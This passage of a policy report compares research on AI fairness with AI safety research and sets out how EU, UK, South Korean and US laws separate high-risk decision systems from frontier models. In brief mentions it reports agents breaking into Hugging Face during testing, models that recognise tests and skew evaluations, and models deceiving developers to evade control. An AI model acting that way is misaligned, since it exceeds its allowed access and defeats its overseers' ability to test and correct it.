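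The study excludes journals and preprints, and co-authorship doesn't show who reads whose work. The fact that the two groups seldom write papers together also doesn't show that they compete for funding. The same is true of heart surgeons and eye surgeons.

### Shared and separate problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the topics of 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers, which included preprints, came from an existing dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks and remedies together, and one of them used it to label each paper from its title and abstract.

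Ethics and safety researchers both study models that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They also study what happens when a model's inputs differ from its training data. Such a difference may be why Epic's sepsis alerts jumped during the pandemic. Ethics researchers ask whether it makes a model less fair, and safety researchers ask whether it makes the model less reliable. Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers discuss automated decisions that people cannot challenge and algorithms that manage workers. Safety papers discuss agents that collude or improve themselves.

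Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged" because both scores were low. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. Racial bias, for example, may be irrelevant to a paper about a software bug.

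Open hostility was rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Those figures depend on scores that were hard to assign. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. They also acknowledge that by studying only published papers, they may have missed arguments made on social media and online forums.

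The strongest case for more collaboration is that fixing one problem can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups.

### How research on race is classified

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the AI safety movement has used money and political influence to shift attention from present harms to existential risks, and that safety research ignores harm to Black people. To test the second claim, they had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using only titles and abstracts. A further round of coding confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

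Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Safety research therefore grew without shrinking ethics research overall, although ethics research might otherwise have grown faster. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2%, which slightly supports the claim that safety research distracts from ethics research.

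Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Across both fields, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race. Of these, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

Part of this result follows from the coding rules, which classify a paper about social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary papers use for racial harm, and where the papers appear. The first is less independent than they suggest, because the rules would already have excluded most papers on racial bias from the safety group. The place of publication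 is a better check, since conference organisers decided it.

Several papers found that toxicity filters, or training meant to make models behave better, harmed speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, although safety measures caused the harm.

Catastrophic risk was also a rare topic in the safety papers. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, deception, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of the work on these subjects appears in company documents and government reports, which the study excludes. Audits of real systems made up only 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers.

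### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports those results. The survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

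The main question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). It sets no deadline, and it includes futures in which people survive but lose control. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

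Nine in ten invited researchers did not respond, so the result depends on whether they would have answered like those who did. People who worry about AI may be more willing to reply, or busy researchers at frontier companies may be less willing. Portfolio reports that those companies' researchers are probably underrepresented anyway, because they now publish less. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

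Forecasts also varied with the wording of the question. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation instead. The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

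Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a nearer and less extreme outcome. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. These included slow-moving harms such as inequality and unemployment.

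The estimates are hard to interpret together. If the 24 risks were independent, the estimates would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the separate estimates don't show by how much. The panel was also not independent of the policy debate, since one participant, Kolt, had already argued for regulating frontier models.

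### Judgments and frequencies

The chance of extinction, unlike the false positive rate in the court example, can't be estimated by counting past cases. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

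A single forecast of a 10% chance of extinction is compatible with either outcome, so it can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's record can, where it should rain on about a hundred of a thousand days given a 10% chance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Her objection is strongest against confident predictions of doom. Researchers can still investigate the steps that a catastrophe would require, for example by testing whether a model helps a novice grow a virus.

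Saeri and colleagues report that experts put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the experts' average opinion. The actual risk could lie far outside it if the experts share a mistaken assumption, which a larger survey would not correct. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

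Such surveys show that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could hold this policy preference whether they thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 50%.

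## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea separate the two

Legislators had to separate the two kinds of system before researchers agreed on how likely a catastrophe is. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one test based on what a system is for and another based on how capable a general-purpose model is. South Korea uses similar tests. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but it has a research institute for the most serious risks.

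### What a system is for

The AI Act calls a system high-risk if its intended use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider, the Act's term for a developer, specifies the intended use in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 6 covers certain regulated products and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 6*).

*High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it would cover tools of the kind in the Workday case. The essential services entry includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets health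 care, systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. The list also includes police tools that assess a person's risk of offending. It also covers tools that help judges apply the law to a case, which would probably include a bail score.

Several of the systems described earlier would fall outside these categories. Software that an insurer used to decide when to stop paying for a patient's care would not be setting a price, and it would count as deciding access to health care under the Act only if the insurer acted for a public authority. Geolitica's software forecast where crimes would happen and did not assess individuals. Robodebt would probably not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

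A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means it automatically evaluates them using personal data. Most of the scores described earlier do this. According to guidance from the European Commission, software that matches jobseekers with vacancies cannot be exempt because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

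The provider decides whether the exemption applies, much as employers in New York decide whether the city's audit law covers their tools. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and shortened the register entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons. This makes a doubtful exemption harder for outsiders to spot.

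Medical software usually becomes high-risk as a regulated product. Article 6 covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, if those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. EU medical device law generally requires this check for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alarm like Epic's would probably qualify. The Omnibus removed machinery, but not medical devices, from this route. It also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

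Since February 2025, the Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A system that estimated a man's risk of offending from his age, address and debts would break this rule. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Lawyers could dispute whether a score such as COMPAS, which draws on criminal records, relies "solely" on profiling. If it does not, it would be legal but classed as high-risk.

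### How capable a model is

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

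Article 51 defines these models by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this threshold.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it.

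A system built only to score job applicants can't meet this test, however many people it wrongly rejects, because it is not a general-purpose model. But if an employer uses a general-purpose model to screen applicants, both sets of rules can apply.

### The duties side by side

| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The provider and the deployer | The provider of the model |
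| Before release | Manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and certify compliance | Notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| During use | The provider monitors the system; the deployer follows the instructions and assigns someone to oversee it | Keep assessing risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
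| People affected | Can ask for an explanation of many significant decisions based on Annex III systems | No equivalent right |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports the maximum fine for general-purpose models. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, or order a provider to withdraw it from the market.

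Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that score people for credit or insurance must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

Most providers of Annex III systems can certify their own compliance without an outside auditor. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models promise, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. On paper, a frontier model therefore faces more outside testing than a hiring system, although outside researchers have found serious faults in predictive systems that developers had already tested.

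### The Code of Practice and discrimination

The Act gives little detail about how a provider should assess systemic risks. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have done so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, requires signatories to assess four risks:

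- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". A provider can therefore comply without resolving the disagreement about probabilities, even though the comparison of expected losses depends on those probabilities.

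Discrimination is not one of the four. The Code's third draft, in March 2025, had put it on a list of optional risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risks from general-purpose models. The group blamed a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts only if advanced capabilities cause it.

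In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that the draft departed from the international scientific report chaired by Bengio, which described general-purpose AI as posing risks to fundamental rights. The comparison would help the critics less today, because the report's 2026 edition no longer has a section on bias.

The final Code goes further than the third draft. Signatories must compile a list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model.

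Discrimination will often fail the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a small model also favours some names over others when it ranks CVs, a provider can conclude that this bias does not come from advanced capabilities and leave it out of the full assessment. The four specified risks do not have to meet this requirement. Signatories must also define measurable capability levels that trigger safeguards for those four, but they may use other criteria for a risk such as discrimination if capability levels don't suit it.

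The drafters had limited room to do otherwise, since the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the most capable models. Leaving biased hiring to the high-risk rules is also reasonable, but those rules do not yet apply.

### The dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
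| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
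| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not automatically move them. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, still gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

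The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties indefinitely if it never redesigned the tool. Software companies update their products often, so how many tools remain exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

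The rules for the most capable models therefore became enforceable 16 months before those for hiring tools, even though predictive systems have caused more documented harm. EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, and employers can't lawfully discriminate whether or not they use software. But applicants and regulators will have to wait for the records and bias checks that would make discrimination easier to prove.

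The European Union has begun enforcement against frontier developers by asking them for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its stronger powers when those are not enough.

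The EU's bans on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, which began in December 2026, don't fit either side of the comparison. General-purpose image tools can do this harm today, but to one victim at a time. The Act prohibits systems that are meant to produce such images, or that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

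### Training compute as a legal test

A developer can calculate training compute in advance. For language models, engineers commonly multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data and by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion weights trained on the same data needs 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it.

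Capability evaluations can't give such early warning because their results arrive after at least some of the training. A model that recognises a test may also distort the results. A regulator can check a compute figure against records of the chips a company used.

However, training compute measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. If a rival found a better training method and matched the first model's abilities with half the compute, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the presumption would not apply to its model, even though that model could help an attacker just as much. Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, which affected how far agents got in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A specialised biological model that does not generate language could fall outside the general-purpose rules altogether.

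A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing becomes cheaper. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. The experts who led drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed it would apply to about five to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

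They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider tests based on capability. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. But raising it involves the same trade-off as raising the cut-off of a bail score. Fewer harmless models would face strict duties, but more models that are dangerous but efficient would escape the presumption.

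Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than for judging how dangerous they are, and Article 51 uses it roughly this way. This approach depends on the AI Office having enough experts to judge contested cases and find dangerous models below the threshold. The drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Critics on both sides

Kolt criticised the draft Act for concentrating on immediate risks at the expense of broader, longer-term ones, and Shevlane and colleagues similarly objected to its focus on high-risk uses. During the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which answers much of this criticism. But the Act does not apply to military systems, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Harm can occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The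 Code fills part of this gap, because signatories agree to assess risks during development too, but signing is voluntary.

The Code's drafters also wanted better protection for whistleblowers. They wanted the AI Office to have a team that follows developments in frontier AI, because its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to do so.

Other critics object to basing the law on risk at all. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, argued in 2021 that the EU should base its regulation of AI on rights instead. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. These critics argue that a company should not decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because each applicant has a right to equal treatment.

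This objection is strong against the claim that complying with the AI Act makes a decision fair, but weaker against the Act as an addition to other laws. An applicant can still sue for discrimination over a tool that meets every AI Act requirement, and records kept under the Act could help prove the case. The Omnibus also strengthened the position of public bodies that enforce equality law, which can now ask the authority supervising an AI system for documents. That authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Such a power would address one of the main obstacles in the Workday case, which is that the company and its customers hold the evidence.

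The objection that companies judge their own risks also applies to frontier models. Signatories to the Code write their own criteria for whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable, although they have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

### The United Kingdom's institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute's founding document included biased outputs among the effects on society it might study. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work would not change.

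The institute is not a regulator, and British equality and data-protection laws apply to an employer that uses a hiring score regardless of the institute's remit. But the remit determines what some of the government's best technical staff examine. The drafters of the EU's Code praised the institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay and hiring quickly. Those experts test whether models can attack computer networks. A rejected applicant who suspects a biased score has to rely on the ordinary regulators or go to court.

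### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one and covers systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas. These include health care, medical devices, hiring, loans, public services, and the use of faces or fingerprints in criminal investigations. The list does not mention bail or sentencing scores, so they would qualify only under its broader wording on decisions that affect a person's rights. Companies that offer high-impact systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight, and be able to explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically possible.

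A separate article applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10²⁶ FLOP. The science ministry can narrow the group according to how advanced and risky the systems are. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Because the threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to South Korea's safety rules.

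The penalties differ much more than the categories do. The maximum fine under South Korea's act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, a frontier developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

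## How American states and the federal government separate the two

The United States has no national law like the EU's AI Act. Several states have passed laws on frontier models or on the use of AI in consequential decisions, and the federal government has tried to limit both kinds of law. Congress is now considering a bill that would move much of the regulation of frontier models to the federal government and leave most rules on consequential decisions to the states.

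### What California's SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for many tasks (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

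A risk from a frontier model is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable, and the model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

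The act also excludes harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

SB 53 does not cover hiring or bail scoring systems, because they are not foundation models. It also does not cover discrimination by a frontier model, because discrimination is not among the causes of harm it lists. Suppose thousands of employers use a frontier model to rank applicants, and a faulty update makes it reject everyone over 50 for a month, costing those applicants $1.5 billion in wages. The harm would not count even if a court accepted the arguments that the update was a single incident and that lost wages are lost property.

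Many fatal mistakes would probably not count either. If a frontier model running a hospital's drug pumps set the wrong doses one night and killed 60 patients, the deaths would exceed the threshold. But an unintended error is not murder or assault, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. Changing the numbers in the law would not bring in either example, because the list of causes excludes them.

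The list also only partly covers cyberattacks, one of the dangers legislators had in mind. It includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If people directed the attack and the model supplied the expertise, the attack would not fit the part about weapons either, because that part doesn't mention cyber weapons. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, people stepped in for important decisions, so even a far more destructive version might not qualify.

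Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### What frontier developers must do

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

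The act sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can legally release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own framework and describes its assessments honestly. The developer must still look for dangers and tell the public what it finds, which is more than California requires for many hiring tools.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, but the intrusion might still qualify if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore not have to report some escapes that injure no one, even though these would give the earliest warning.

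New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois passed its own frontier bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, calls the three laws "closely related" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill that would override them.

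### Colorado's two acts on consequential decisions

Colorado's law covers software based on the decisions it is used for, regardless of how much computing went into it. Governor Jared Polis signed the original act in May 2024 after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it. Legislators argued over it for two years. On 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

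National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists the seven areas the new act covers: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A bail or sentencing score doesn't fit easily into any of them. The table combines that article's comparison of the two acts with another published by Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles.

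| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems it covers | Those whose output assists a decision and could alter it | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and does affect the outcome |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management | A programme and annual impact assessments | Neither |
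| Notice before use | Includes the system's purpose and the nature of the decision | Says that a system is in use and how to find out more |
| Human review of a refusal | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Suppose a company uses a score to reject 90,000 of 100,000 applicants. Under the new act, the company can use a link in the job advertisement to tell applicants that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then ask what kinds of personal data the system used, correct any errors in the data, and request reconsideration by a trained person with the power to overturn the result.

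The protection this gives applicants depends partly on what "commercially reasonable" means. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing all 90,000 rejections would take 15,000 hours, and the company could plausibly refuse. If only 2% of rejected applicants asked, the reviews would take 300 hours, and a refusal would be much harder to justify. The phrase is likely to be a focus of the attorney general's rules, according to National Law Review.

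Even with a generous right to review, each applicant learns only about their own case, which may not reveal bias. Obermeyer's team, for example, found the bias in a health-care score only by comparing thousands of patients. The 2024 act's impact assessments would have given companies a reason to make such comparisons. SB 26-189 does not require impact assessments, but it makes companies keep compliance records for three years. According to Mondaq, these records will probably have to include a system's inputs and outputs, which investigators could use to make such comparisons themselves.

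Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Applicants can't sue under it, but they can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and complying with the act is not a defence. If they win, the developer and the employer each pay according to their share of the fault. The developer is not liable for uses it neither intended nor advertised. In a case like the one against Workday, these rules would encourage each company to blame the other.

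Colorado replaced its first AI act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The cases therefore never settled whether a state may require companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuits may have added pressure to replace the act, but they can't fully explain the decision, because Governor Polis had wanted changes from the beginning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

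### Rules on decisions in California and Illinois

California has reached a similar result through privacy regulations. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must notify people, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. According to Mondaq, these regulations exclude systems whose output a person meaningfully reviews, while Colorado's act has no such automatic exclusion. An employer whose recruiters check every score could be exempt in California but in Colorado would have to show that the score did not affect the outcome.

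Illinois went further on discrimination with HB 3773, in force since January 2026. The law forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. It is closer to Colorado's abandoned duty of care than anything in Colorado's new act, although it covers only employment.

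### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The right to sue over discrimination matters more when new laws don't require companies to look for it. But federal agencies have become much less willing to bring such cases. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump told them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the basis of job applicants' claim against Workday. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, then decided to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

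Workers can still bring their own disparate impact cases, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main statute on employment discrimination in 1991 and the order did not repeal that law. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand a company's records without first finding a rejected applicant willing to spend years in court.

The retreat may matter more in criminal justice. Until it repealed the rule in December 2025, the Justice Department barred police forces and courts that received its funding from using practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect. Only the government could enforce the rule, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that individuals could not sue to enforce such regulations. A defendant who believes that a risk score disadvantages Black people can still claim intentional discrimination, but that is very hard to prove against a formula that doesn't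 use race.

The rules on the federal government's own use of AI changed less. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. These included an instruction to look for unfair differences between groups and reduce them. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and removed that instruction, but agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Federal agencies must therefore carry out an impact assessment that Colorado no longer plans to require of private employers.

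### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. The first federal attempts to preempt state AI laws covered both frontier models and predictive systems. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Executive Order 14365 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous".

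In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden wherever they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no authority to override state law. Without a new statute, courts would have to decide who is right.

The technology industry argues that complying with many different state laws is expensive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), as saying the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". He warned that small companies might leave some states. CCIA's chief economist estimates that federal preemption of state laws would benefit the federal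 budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better guide to what companies have to follow, but it includes laws on many subjects unrelated to hiring scores or frontier models.

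Later proposals tried to separate regulating models from regulating their use. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, but left in place state rules on how people use them. The blocked laws would have included a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

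A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft, fearing that companies would use the clause in court against other state laws. Trahan and Obernolte then divided the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

### The FRONTIER Act's proposed division

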